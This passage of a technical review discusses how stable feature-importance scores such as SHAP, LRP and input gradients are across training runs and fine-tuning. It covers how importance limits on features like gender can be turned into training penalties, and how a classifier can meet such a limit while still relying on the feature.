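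Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, gives figures for SHAP on 24 tabular datasets. The study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression, and kept the test cases where all five predicted the same class. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' scores was below 0.5. A smaller comparison included neural networks:

| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation | Share of pairs below 0.5 |
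|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Neural network and tree-based model | 0.509 | 48.8% |

Developers usually apply importance penalties to neural networks, which agreed least with other models of their own type. Thackshanaramana attributes most disagreement to the type of model and argues that random variation in training explains none of it, because XGBoost models trained with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1. But XGBoost, a tree-based method, does no random sampling at its default settings, so the different seeds probably produced the same model each time. The lower agreement between neural networks suggests that seeds matter a great deal.

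One of the study's cases, which compares logistic regression and XGBoost on the Adult census data, resembles a real audit. Across 200 people for whom the two models predicted the same income class, sex was consistently among the three most important features for logistic regression, while the top three for XGBoost were marital status, relationship and occupation. One model could therefore pass a limit on the importance of sex while the other failed. That might be correct, since models that predict the same class can still respond differently when someone's recorded sex changes. An auditor could check by switching the recorded sex in the inputs to both models.

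Scores agree better across seeds when less of the network is retrained. Crawford, Margalit and colleagues (2020), in *Validation and generalization of pixel-wise relevance in convolutional neural networks*, tested LRP on 20 VGG-16 face classifiers after retraining only the last layer. They covered the pixels that one model's LRP scores ranked highest and measured another model's accuracy. When the models differed only in the starting weights of the last layer, accuracy fell about as much as when the pixels were selected using the model's own scores. With only 20 models, the test could have missed a modest difference. Scores transferred much less well between models pretrained on different datasets, although every model was more than 98% accurate. Models pretrained on general photographs used hair more, and those pretrained on faces used the eyes and nose more.

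Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, found much the same with newer networks and other scores. They froze several pretrained image networks and trained a small final part ten times on each to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated images. Score maps were mostly consistent across the ten versions of each network, but maps from different networks generally agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted equally well.

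Some models trained from scratch are also consistent. *Explainable Intrusion and Anomaly Detection for IoT Sensor Networks* compares the ten features with the highest SHAP scores across five seeds. The number of features shared by two lists, divided by the number of distinct features across both, averaged 0.87 on one dataset and 0.81 on the other. Two lists of ten that share nine features have a value of 0.82.

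Models agree less on which features matter when there are thousands of them. *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods* compares the top 100 features in models that predict cancer survival from gene activity, each trained on a different part of the data. Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and records the loss of accuracy, had a median agreement of about 0.02, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. DeepSHAP, a propagation method, exceeded 0.41 on one type of brain tumour. Methods based on gradients and propagation were markedly more stable overall.

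*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes sampling noise in SHAP scores. Sampling noise can add to the apparent variation between runs, so only differences clearly above it are evidence about the models.

### One model before and after further training

Developers often fine-tune a trained network, training it further on new data or with more of its layers free to change. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) compared score maps for chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning. They first trained only the final part of three networks, then continued training with more layers free to change. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times, so corrected mistakes could not explain the changes.

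The overlap between the highlighted regions in the old and new maps was calculated by dividing the area they shared by the total area they covered. A value of 1 means the region did not change.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

If the two regions are equally large, a value of 0.383 means that about 55% of each overlaps the other. A mask drawn to fit the old map could therefore miss much of what the new map highlights, even on images where the diagnosis stayed correct.

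LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ both combine gradients with a network's internal activations, but which network changed least depends on the method used. InceptionV3 and DenseNet201 swap places between the two methods, while ResNet50V2 comes last under both. Elangovan and Ting conclude that a claim about stability should always name the scoring method. They did not test LRP or measure whether the networks' reliance on the highlighted regions had changed.

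*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested old scores on new models more directly. It altered the five features that an earlier model's explanation ranked highest and measured how much the current model's output changed. The change was 0.72 to 0.77 times as large as when the features came from the current model's own explanation. This gap stayed about the same over four successive periods, so old scores were immediately less accurate but did not keep getting worse.

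Developers can track such changes while training is still running. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) defines the drift for one input as

$$d_t = 1 - \rho(E_t, E_{t-1}),$$

where $E_t$ is the list of importance scores after training pass $t$ and $\rho$ is the rank correlation. It then averages the drift over a fixed set of inputs. A low average means that the order of the features has settled, but a limit can still fail. If three features score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05 after one pass and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.25 after the next, the order is the same and the drift is 0. Yet the third feature has gone from meeting a limit of 0.1 to breaking it. Developers should therefore also record the limited feature's own score.

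### Keeping a limit through retraining

A developer should therefore calculate the penalty using scores from the current weights. If the limit applies to directions inside a network, the developer should use the current directions.

Before training begins, the developer should fix the LRP rule and also decide how to treat biases, fold batch normalisation and code the inputs, and which baseline to use, if any. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting choices like these. Fixing these choices does not stop the optimiser from moving from $f$ to $g$, because both fit in the same architecture under the same rule. To guard against that, the developer needs an implementation-invariant score or a separate check of how much the output changes when the feature changes.

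A single successful run is weak evidence that the procedure works reliably. If one run in five breaks the limit, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, while ten runs have an 89% chance of revealing it. Averaging the scores over runs can also hide a violation. Gender scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.34 average 0.09, which meets a limit of 0.1, although the last model's score is more than three times the limit. For gradients, the average is the score of a combined model that averages the five models' outputs, so it is the right number only if the lender uses that combined model.

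Later updates need the same test. If the lender fine-tunes the model on new records without the penalty, and gender still helps to predict repayment in those records, training will tend to bring back the model's reliance on gender. Keeping the penalty during updates reduces this risk, but the lender still needs to measure the result. For small updates, *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* offers a way to calculate in advance how far a gradient-based score could move. *Delta-Audit* (2025) compares the shift in scores after an update with the shift in the model's behaviour. If the score for gender falls after an update but switching the gender code changes the output as much as before, the update has lowered the score without reducing the model's reliance on gender.

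## Writing the limit into the training loss

After choosing a score and fixing its settings, a developer still has to turn the limit into a penalty that training can reduce. The penalty can apply to the score's absolute size or its share of the total, and to each person's score or the average over everyone. A model can therefore meet the limit under one penalty but exceed it under another that uses the same score.

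### Penalising the gradients of masked features

The penalty of Ross and colleagues acts on the input gradients of features that an annotator has marked as irrelevant. Let $A_{nd}$ be 1 if the annotator marked feature $d$ in example $n$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p_{nk}$ be the predicted probability of class $k$. The full loss is

$$\sum_n \ell(f_\theta(x_n), y_n) + \lambda \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log p_{nk}\Big)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

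The last term is an ordinary penalty on large weights. Ross and colleagues considered requiring large gradients on the relevant features. They decided against it because an accurate model can have small gradients on those features for inputs far from its decision boundary, and because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be.

They differentiate the sum of the log probabilities because it worked best in their tests. The choice of output affects which examples the penalty acts on. Suppose there are two classes, $p$ is the probability of the first, and $s$ is the rate at which the feature changes the difference between the two logits (the raw class scores before the network converts them into probabilities). With $s = 2$, the gradients are:

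| Output | Gradient | At $p = 0.5$ | At $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | $p(1-p)s$ | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Sum of log probabilities | $(1-2p)s$ | 0 | −1.96 |
| Difference between logits | $s$ | 2 | 2 |

If the penalty uses the sum of log probabilities, an applicant exactly on the decision boundary adds nothing to it, even though switching the gender code is most likely to change the decision there. If it uses the probability, applicants about whom the model is confident add almost nothing. *Deep Relevance Regularization* (Etmann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) recommends logits, because a penalty on probabilities is strictest for the examples that are hardest for the network, and these examples need the most flexibility.

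Besides the digit images with grey squares, Ross and colleagues tested their penalty on a small table of 100 examples. They joined 30 measurements of breast tumours to four measurements of iris flowers, so that each type of tumour always came with the same species of flower. An ordinary network was right 92% of the time on average, but only 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. After they penalised the gradients on the flower measurements, accuracy was nearly identical whether or not the test data included those measurements. The penalty had therefore reduced the network's reliance on the flower measurements as well as its gradients.

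The method can also work without an annotator. Ross and colleagues trained an ordinary network, marked the features with the largest gradients in each example, and trained a second network with a penalty on those features. They then repeated the procedure. On the digit images, one repetition restored the accuracy reached on digits without squares, but by the last repetition the network had begun to use the squares again in some cases. Someone who knows the subject still has to choose among the resulting models.

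In *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross (2018) treats this penalty as one of a larger family, along with penalties that encourage sparse gradients and penalties on second derivatives.

### Turning a threshold into a penalty

The masked-gradient penalty aims for a score of zero. Picchiotti and Gori allow any threshold $c$. With the scores rescaled so that the top feature has importance 1, the breach for feature $i$ is

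$$l_i = \frac{\max(I_i - c,\, 0)}{1 - c} .$$

The breach is 0 for any score within the limit and 1 for the top feature. When $c = 0.1$, a score of 0.55 gives a breach of $0.45/0.9 = 0.5$.

They then combine several limits with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value between 0 and 1. A t-norm gives the truth value of "A and B", for example by multiplying the truth values of A and B. $\Phi$ is the average truth value over all examples, and the penalty is $\lambda(1 - \Phi)$.

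These definitions are inconsistent, because the breach $l_i$ is 0 when the limit holds, but the penalty requires a truth value of 1 in that case. If a programmer inserts $l_i$ directly into the penalty, a model that meets every limit receives the full penalty $\lambda$, and a model in which gender is always the top feature receives none.

An implementation must therefore either use $1 - l_i$ as the truth value or keep $l_i$ as a breach and add $\lambda l_i$ to the loss. For a single feature, the two give the same penalty. For two features with breaches of 0.5 and 0.2, multiplying the truth values gives $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ and a penalty of $0.6\lambda$, while adding the breaches gives $0.7\lambda$. Gender's importance fell in Picchiotti and Gori's experiment, so their program presumably gets the direction of the penalty right.

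The rescaling causes a different problem when gender is the top feature. The program then divides gender's score by itself, so the result stays at 1 under small changes to the weights. The derivative of the penalty is therefore zero, and the penalty gives the optimiser no guidance for exactly those applicants for whom gender matters most. A developer can avoid this by treating the divisor as a constant during differentiation, or by limiting the unscaled score. The second option also prevents training from meeting the limit by raising another feature's score. For example, if gender scores 0.5 and loan duration scores 1, gender's relative importance is 0.5. If duration's score rises to 5, gender's relative importance drops to 0.1 although its own score is unchanged.

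Picchiotti and Gori first tried their method on data about 1,000 German bank customers, using LRP scores and a network with 16 hidden neurons. Gender was the third most important feature on average, behind the duration and amount of the loan. With $c = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, gender's average LRP score on the test data fell to about zero and the importance of the customer's job rose. They conclude that gender had become useless to the model, but their only evidence in this experiment is the score they optimised.

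They also penalised features correlated with gender, with a strength of $\lambda$ times the correlation. Age had a correlation of 0.16 with gender, so its penalty strength was $0.05 \times 0.16 = 0.008$, and its importance fell too. This rule needs the absolute value of the correlation, because a feature with a correlation of −0.3 would otherwise get a strength of −0.015, and making that feature more important would lower the loss.

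Their translation of fairness criteria into limits has a similar gap. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions for both groups, and they express it as a score below $c$ for everyone. Equalised odds requires those rates to be equal among people with the same true label, and they express it as a score below $c$ for everyone with a positive label and everyone with a negative label. Everyone has one label or the other, so the two limits are identical, even though the criteria differ and can conflict.

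### What an average can hide

The logical formula applies to every person, but the penalty uses an average. Suppose gender has an importance of 0.9 for 50 applicants and 0.005 for the other 950. The average is about 0.05, well below a limit of 0.1, even though gender nearly decides the outcome for one applicant in twenty.

Calculating each person's breach before averaging is better, because the 950 low scores then cannot cancel the 50 high ones. The average breach is 0.044, which adds only 0.0022 to the loss when $\lambda = 0.05$. Using gender for those 50 people may reduce the prediction loss by more than that. Squaring the breaches gives more weight to large ones. The average breach is 0.044 whether 50 people each have a breach of 0.89 or 444 people each have a breach of 0.1, but the average squared breach is about nine times as high in the first case. Developers should also report the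 highest score and the share of people above the limit.

Picchiotti and Gori's larger test used the Adult census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They limited the importance of race, with $c = 0$, in a network with four hidden neurons, but they do not name the importance score they used. As they raised the penalty strength from 0 to 0.5, ROC-AUC hardly changed, and the counterfactual difference reached zero. This difference is the change in one racial group's share of high-income predictions when the recorded race of everyone in the group is switched. A value of zero is good evidence that the model had stopped using the race column, but not proof, because opposite changes in individual predictions cancel out in the group's share.

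The group measures did not reach parity, because other columns carry information about race. One of these measures, the equal-odds difference, compares the rates of high-income predictions in the two racial groups, separately for people who actually earn more than $50,000 and for those who do not, and averages the two gaps. Picchiotti and Gori compared several methods on this measure. In their own method, they also penalised the correlated features.

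| Method | ROC-AUC | Equal-odds difference (0 is parity) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.809 | −0.104 |
| Deleting the race column | 0.781 | −0.080 |
| Reweighting the training records | 0.792 | −0.062 |
| Undersampling the training records | 0.797 | −0.036 |
| Importance limits | 0.810 | −0.063 |

The importance limits closed about 40% of the gap without reducing accuracy. Undersampling closed about 65% but lowered ROC-AUC by 0.012, so a lender who cares most about the gap would prefer undersampling.

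The lower ROC-AUC from deleting the race column casts some doubt on the comparison. A network trained without that column could learn the same function as a model that really ignores race, so the gap probably comes from variation between training runs of a very small network. Picchiotti and Gori report one value per method with no spread, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are weak evidence.

### Penalising LRP scores without a mask

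Sometimes nobody knows in advance which features are misleading. Etmann and colleagues faced this problem when they classified tumours from mass spectra, which record how much of each molecular mass a tissue sample contains. Two laboratories, in Bremen and Trier, measured the same samples from 99 patients with breast cancer and 84 with ovarian cancer. The two kinds of tissue were on separate blocks, so a network could learn to recognise the block instead of the tumour.

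Etmann and colleagues assumed that only a few masses are relevant, and penalised all the LRP scores:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_i |R_i| + \lambda_2 \sum_i R_i^2 .$$

The sum of absolute values favours models in which most scores are zero. Alone, it may keep only one of several correlated features, which would be a drawback here because a single molecule produces several neighbouring peaks. The sum of squares counteracts this by favouring an even split. If two features share a total relevance of 2, the absolute values add up to 2 however they share it, but the squares add up to 4 for $(2, 0)$ and 2 for $(1, 1)$. Etmann and colleagues compute the scores with the basic LRP rule, as gradient times input, so their results are evidence about that score rather than about LRP rules in general.

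They trained each network on one laboratory's data and tested it on different patients measured in the other laboratory. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, which is 50% for guessing. Ordinary networks reached 37.3%, which suggests that they had learned differences between the blocks that did not hold in the other laboratory. The penalty raised balanced accuracy to 77.4%, while an ordinary penalty on the weights did not help. However, a much simpler model, a linear classifier on selected peaks, did almost as well, at 75.5%.

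### Penalising LRP scores in the background

Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, combine LRP with masks. They call a network trained this way an ISNet. Its loss is $(1 - P)$ times the task loss plus $P$ times an LRP penalty, with $P$ between 0 and 1. They use the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ in every layer except the first, where a related rule accounts for the allowed range of pixel values.

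The penalty takes the absolute value of every pixel's score and divides it by the average in the foreground, such as the lungs in an X-ray. It then combines the resulting background values into a single number $r$ and adds $\ln(1 + r)$ to the loss. Because of the division, the network cannot lower the penalty by shrinking all its scores by the same factor.

To calculate $r$, the program sorts the background scores from highest to lowest and takes a weighted average, with each weight $d$ times the one before. Setting $d = 1$ gives the ordinary mean and $d = 0$ the maximum. Four background pixels with scores of 8, 0, 0 and 0 have the same mean as four pixels that each score 2. With $d = 0.5$, $r$ is 4.27 for the first set and 2 for the second. A lower $d$ therefore makes it harder to hide a small, influential mark in a large background, but it can also make training less stable.

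Another term penalises the total foreground relevance when it leaves a normal range. This prevents training from producing score maps that are zero everywhere or that grow without limit.

Every training image needs one score map per class, because a square in the background can help class A win by lowering the logits of classes B and C without raising A's own. A penalty on the map for class A alone would miss this. In preliminary tests, Bassi and colleagues had no success with the gamma rule or the LRP-αβ rule. They fault the gamma rule for ignoring negative evidence and say the LRP-αβ rule lacks the theoretical justification that supports the epsilon rule.

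To test the method, they added a triangle, circle or square to the background of each training image according to its class. They then tested the networks on images with the same shapes, with no shapes, and with misleading shapes. The table gives the three F1 scores in that order. The F1 score accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, and its best value is 1.

| Method | Three dog breeds | Chest X-rays | Faces |
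|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.93 / 0.42 / 0.07 | 0.78 / 0.43 / 0.20 | 0.97 / 0.64 / 0.40 |
| Input gradient penalty | 0.85 / 0.55 / 0.30 | 0.46 / 0.46 / 0.43 | 0.79 / 0.77 / 0.56 |
| Gradient times input penalty | 0.55 / 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.54 / 0.54 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.50 |
| LRP penalty | 0.55 / 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.78 / 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.81 / 0.81 / 0.81 |
| Background removed by another network | 0.52 / 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.62 / 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.79 / 0.79 |

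With the LRP penalty, the shapes had no measurable effect, and the networks scored about the same on dogs and faces as ordinary networks trained without any shapes (0.56 and 0.80). The gradient-times-input penalty did equally well on the dogs, where the network had 19 layers. On the faces, where the network had 121 layers, it removed the effect of the shapes but also made the network much worse at the task.

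Bassi and colleagues also tested natural shortcuts. They trained networks to detect COVID-19 on X-rays from mixed sources, so the backgrounds contained clues about the diagnosis, and then tested the networks on images from other hospitals. The F1 score was 0.55 without a penalty, 0.55 with the input gradient penalty and 0.77 with the LRP penalty. For tuberculosis, the scores were 0.57, 0.66 and 0.74. These results are useful because they measure performance on new data, whereas a clean LRP map would only show that training had lowered the LRP scores it was meant to lower.

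### Reducing the number of score maps

With one map per class, training time grows in proportion to the number of classes. Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, propose three versions that need only one or two maps per image:

- The Dual version propagates relevance from all classes at once. A background patch that scores +3 for one class and −3 for another would then vanish from the map, so this version also penalises a second map from the positive-only rule, in which nothing can cancel.
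- The Selective version explains the log-odds of the least likely class, $\ln(P_c/(1 - P_c))$, where $P_c$ is that class's probability. This number depends on the logits of all the classes.
- The Stochastic version explains one randomly chosen class per image. It picks the winning class half of the time.

They tested these versions on photographs of 120 dog breeds, with a number in the background that identified the breed. Training took about one day with the new versions and would have taken about two months with the original method. Without a penalty, ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.55 when they removed the numbers and to 0.45 when the numbers were misleading. In all three tests, ROC-AUC stayed at about 0.91 for the Dual version, 0.86 for the Stochastic version and 0.80 for the Selective version. Adding penalties on LRP maps inside the network raised the Selective version to 0.90.

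The input gradient penalty largely failed here, with ROC-AUC falling from 0.94 to 0.57 and 0.47. Bassi and colleagues found that training had reduced the penalty by shrinking the gradients instead of moving them onto the dogs. A penalty on absolute gradient size makes this easy, because halving all the logits halves every logit gradient without changing the predicted class.

The advantage of LRP did not appear on small images. On handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels with a misleading background pixel, accuracy was 96.7% with the input gradient penalty and between 96.7% and 98.5% with the LRP penalties. Ross and colleagues had also succeeded with the input gradient penalty on similar images. The evidence favoring LRP is therefore limited to deep networks and large images, and it comes from the group that developed the LRP penalty and also tuned the competing methods.

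### How training changes a score

To lower a penalty, the optimiser needs the derivative of the score with respect to each weight. Take a network with a single hidden neuron,

$$f = v \cdot \mathrm{relu}(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b),$$

where $x_1$ is the gender code. When the neuron is on, the input gradient for gender is $g = v w_1$. The penalty $g^2$ has the derivative $2gv$ with respect to $w_1$ and $2gw_1$ with respect to $v$. With $v = 2$ and $w_1 = 0.3$, the gradient is 0.6 and the two derivatives are 2.4 and 0.36. If the penalty strength is 0.5 and the step size 0.1, one step on the penalty alone changes $w_1$ to 0.18 and $v$ to 1.982, so the gradient falls to 0.36. In real training, the derivatives of the task loss also enter the step and may partly cancel it.

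The derivatives with respect to $w_2$ and $b$ are zero, even though these parameters help determine whether the neuron is on. Lowering $b$ far enough would switch the neuron off and make the gradient jump from 0.6 to 0, but the penalty's derivative does not reflect such jumps. Differentiating a penalty on gradients requires second derivatives, and those of a ReLU are zero wherever they exist. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus avoids this problem.

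The epsilon rule has a similar smoothing effect. Bassi and colleagues show that an ordinary backward pass through a ReLU network can compute it with one change. Where the gradient multiplies by 1 for an active neuron, the epsilon rule multiplies by $z/(z + \varepsilon)$, where $z$ is the neuron's value. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this factor is 0.09 at $z = 0.001$, 0.5 at $z = 0.01$ and 0.99 at $z = 1$. It rises continuously from 0, so the penalty now has a nonzero derivative with respect to $b$ as long as the neuron is on. The derivative of the factor is 25 at $z = 0.01$ but only about 0.01 at $z = 1$, so the penalty's derivative comes mainly from neurons that are barely active, and neurons that are off still contribute nothing to it.

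Bassi and colleagues emphasise another benefit, that neurons with tiny values add less noise to the map. Both effects could explain why the epsilon rule trained better than gradient times input in the 121-layer network, but their experiments do not separate the two effects.

Exact SHAP values usually take too much computation to use in a training penalty. In *Shapley Explanation Networks*, Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021) avoid most of this computation by requiring the model to be built from modules that each depend on only a few inputs, usually two to four. A module with four inputs needs just 16 evaluations, and the network calculates the values as part of its prediction. The shallow version adds up the modules' outputs and gives exact Shapley values for the whole network. The deep version's scores still add up to the prediction, but they are not guaranteed to be exact Shapley values.

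### Choosing the penalty strength

Penalty strengths are not comparable across scores. Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000, Picchiotti and Gori used 0.05 on the bank data, and Etmann and colleagues searched between 0.00001 and 0.01. Developers usually choose such settings by validation accuracy. This fails if the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, because the model that uses the shortcut will look best.

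Ross and colleagues recommend raising the penalty's strength until the penalty and the task loss are about equally large. In their experiment, test accuracy was highest in that range, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. Bassi and colleagues add an artificial shortcut to the training images and validate on images without it, which shows whether the penalty is strong enough to make the network ignore a shortcut.

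Etmann and colleagues validated on patients from the training laboratory, then chose the next higher penalty strength on their list because they expected data from another laboratory to need a stricter model. Their search involved 360 networks and took about 25 days on a graphics processor, although a single network took less than two hours. Searching for a good strength can therefore require far more computation than the penalty itself.

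A developer can also raise the penalty's strength until the score meets the stated limit on held-out data. Whether this works depends on the shape of the penalty. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the task loss is $(r - 0.6)^2/2$, where $r$ is gender's score, so the task alone favours a score of 0.6. The table shows where the score settles in training under a linear penalty, $\lambda\max(0, r - 0.1)$, and under a squared penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\max(0, r - 0.1)^2$.

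| Strength $\lambda$ | Linear penalty | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Once $\lambda$ reaches 0.5, which is the slope of the task loss at the limit, the linear penalty meets the limit exactly. The squared penalty never fully meets it, because its slope vanishes as the breach shrinks. But the squared penalty is better at reducing a few very large breaches, so a developer may want to use both.

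All the experiments above kept the penalty strength fixed during training. A standard alternative in constrained optimisation is a multiplier that rises while the limit is broken and falls when the score is below it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(r - c)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size. In the same example, with $\eta = 0.5$ and a starting strength of 0, the score falls from 0.6 to 0.35, then 0.225, then 0.16, and approaches 0.1 as $\lambda$ approaches 0.5. The developer does not have to guess the right strength in advance.

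This process is not guaranteed to settle in a neural network. If the derivative of the score is zero, as it is for a rescaled score when gender is the top feature, the multiplier rises without affecting the score. The developer also has to decide what each multiplier measures. In the example with 1,000 applicants, a multiplier for the average score would fall to zero, because the average of 0.05 is within the limit. With a separate multiplier for each applicant, the penalty would keep growing for the 50 people with a score of 0.9. But each multiplier stops rising once its score is within the limit, even if the model's reliance on gender has not fallen.

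## How a model can meet the limit and still rely on the feature

Training can lower the score for gender without making the model use gender less, even if no one intends this. For example, it can change the shape of the model's function between the two gender codes or the size of another feature's score.

### Flat at the recorded values

The S-shaped curve in the first section was almost flat at both gender codes. A small ReLU network can be exactly flat there. If $t$ is the code, 0 for women and 1 for men, its output can be

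$$f(t) = 2a\,\big[\mathrm{relu}(t - 0.25) - \mathrm{relu}(t - 0.75)\big].$$

This function is 0 up to $t = 0.25$, rises to $a$ at $t = 0.75$, and stays there. Switching the code from 0 to 1 changes the output by $a$. But the slope is zero at both codes, so a penalty on the input gradient is also zero, however large $\lambda$ is.

The basic LRP rule also gives $t$ a score of zero if the biases keep their share of the relevance. For a man, the two hidden neurons have values of 0.75 and 0.25, and their relevances are $1.5a$ and $-0.5a$. The first neuron's value is 1 from $t$ minus 0.25 from its bias, so $t$ receives $2a$ and the bias receives $-0.5a$. The second neuron's value is 1 from $t$ minus 0.75 from its bias, so $t$ receives $-2a$ and the bias receives $1.5a$. The two amounts for $t$ cancel, and the biases receive the whole output, $a$.

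The original LRP paper, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach et al., 2015), lets the program pass the biases' relevance on to the inputs. If $t$ is the only input, it then gets the correct score of $a$. But if a credit model has five inputs and the program divides the biases' relevance equally, gender gets only $a/5$, and so do four features that this function ignores. Building the network without biases does not help either. If some column $x$ equals 1 in every record, $\mathrm{relu}(t - 0.25x)$ equals $\mathrm{relu}(t - 0.25)$, and $x$ gets the relevance that the bias would have received.

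Other LRP rules may notice the effect, depending on how the network computes it. The network

$$g(t) = a - 2a\,\mathrm{relu}(0.75 - t) + 2a\,\mathrm{relu}(0.25 - t)$$

has the same output as $f$ for every $t$. The table gives the scores for a man when $a = 1$.

| Score | Network $f$ | Network $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Basic LRP | 0 | 0 |
| Epsilon LRP, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 0.05 | 0 |
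| Positive-only LRP | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change in output when the code is switched | 1 | 1 |

In $g$, both hidden neurons are off for men, so no relevance can reach $t$ through them.

Integrated gradients give the right answer because they include the slope between the codes. With four evenly spaced points, at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, the slopes are 0, $2a$, $2a$ and 0, which average $a$. But if training always uses the same four points, the function can rise only between 0.4 and 0.6, where none of them lies. Choosing new random points for each batch prevents this.

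The baseline also has to be a code that occurs in the data. Kindermans and colleagues showed that recoding the inputs changes integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Suppose the codes are 1 for women and 2 for men, and the model outputs 0 for women and $a$ for men. No record has the code 0, so the model's output at 0 can be anything. If it is $a/2$, women score $-a/2$ and men score $a/2$, and both scores are only half as large as $a$, the effect of switching the code.

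Ordinary optimisation can produce such functions. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, trained a small network on points with two features and penalised the gradient on the second. The resulting class boundary was almost vertical at every training point, as the penalty required, but it curved between those points, so the second feature still affected the classification. The curve straightened only when they added a strong penalty on large weights, which makes the whole function smoother and can reduce accuracy.

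### What the training data leave open

The task loss depends only on the model's outputs for the training examples. The gradient at an example depends on the outputs for slightly different inputs, which usually do not appear in the data. Two models can therefore have the same task loss and very different gradients.

A function with two adjustable numbers shows what a penalty does with this freedom:

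$$f(t) = a\,t + s\,(t - 3t^2 + 2t^3).$$

The expression in brackets is 0 at both gender codes, so the model outputs 0 for women and $a$ for men, whatever $s$ is. Its slope is 1 at both codes, so the gradient of $f$ there is $a + s$. Suppose the task loss is $(a - 0.6)^2/2$ and the penalty is $\lambda(a + s)^2$. A model that doesn't use gender, with $a = s = 0$, has a total loss of 0.18. Setting $a = 0.6$ and $s = -0.6$ reduces the total loss to 0, even though switching the gender code then changes the output by 0.6.

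Gradient descent from $a = 0.6$ and $s = 0$ first lowers both, because the penalty pushes on them equally. The task loss then pulls $a$ back to 0.6 while $s$ continues down to $-0.6$. Raising $\lambda$ does not change this endpoint. If $s$ had to stay at 0, the model would be linear, and the same penalty with $\lambda = 1$ would lower $a$ to 0.2. The penalty reduces reliance in the linear model because lowering $a$ is the only way to lower the gradient.

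More recorded values do not necessarily solve the problem. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding a low, rapid wave can change gradients greatly while hardly changing the loss. Let $t$ be a person's age in centuries, and take

$$f(t) = t - \frac{\sin(200\pi t)}{200\pi}.$$

The slope is zero at every whole year of age. Yet the function never differs from $f(t) = t$ by more than 0.0016, so the output is almost exactly proportional to age. If the bank records ages in whole years, this model meets a gradient limit of zero for every customer.

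Image data determine even less of the model's behavior. A dataset rarely contains two photographs that differ only in the background, so it provides little direct evidence about what the output should be when only the background changes.

Srinivas and Fleuret also found that training can change gradients without a matching change in accuracy. They trained the image network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, with different extra terms in the loss. The network was 74.9% accurate with a term that made its gradients worse at identifying unimportant pixels, and 72.2% accurate with one that made them better. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the gradients describe the model well.

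### Adding the same amount to every logit

A classifier turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between them. Compare two models for two classes:

$$(x_1 + x_2,\; 0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (x_1,\; -x_2).$$

The first logit exceeds the second by $x_1 + x_2$ in both models, so the two models always give the same probabilities. But the gradient of the first logit with respect to $x_2$ is 1 in the first model and 0 in the second. If a developer penalises only that gradient, training can move from the first model to the second without changing the task loss.

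Srinivas and Fleuret state more generally that adding the same function of the inputs to every logit leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged but can give a single logit any gradient. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could therefore produce models that behave identically near an input but have very different score maps. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) reports that deliberate changes to a network can distort its score maps without changing its predictions.

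A removal test can also miss a model's reliance on a feature if it measures a logit instead of a probability. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers the first logit by 1 in the first model but doesn't change it in the second. The probability of the first class falls from 0.88 to 0.73 in both. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy.

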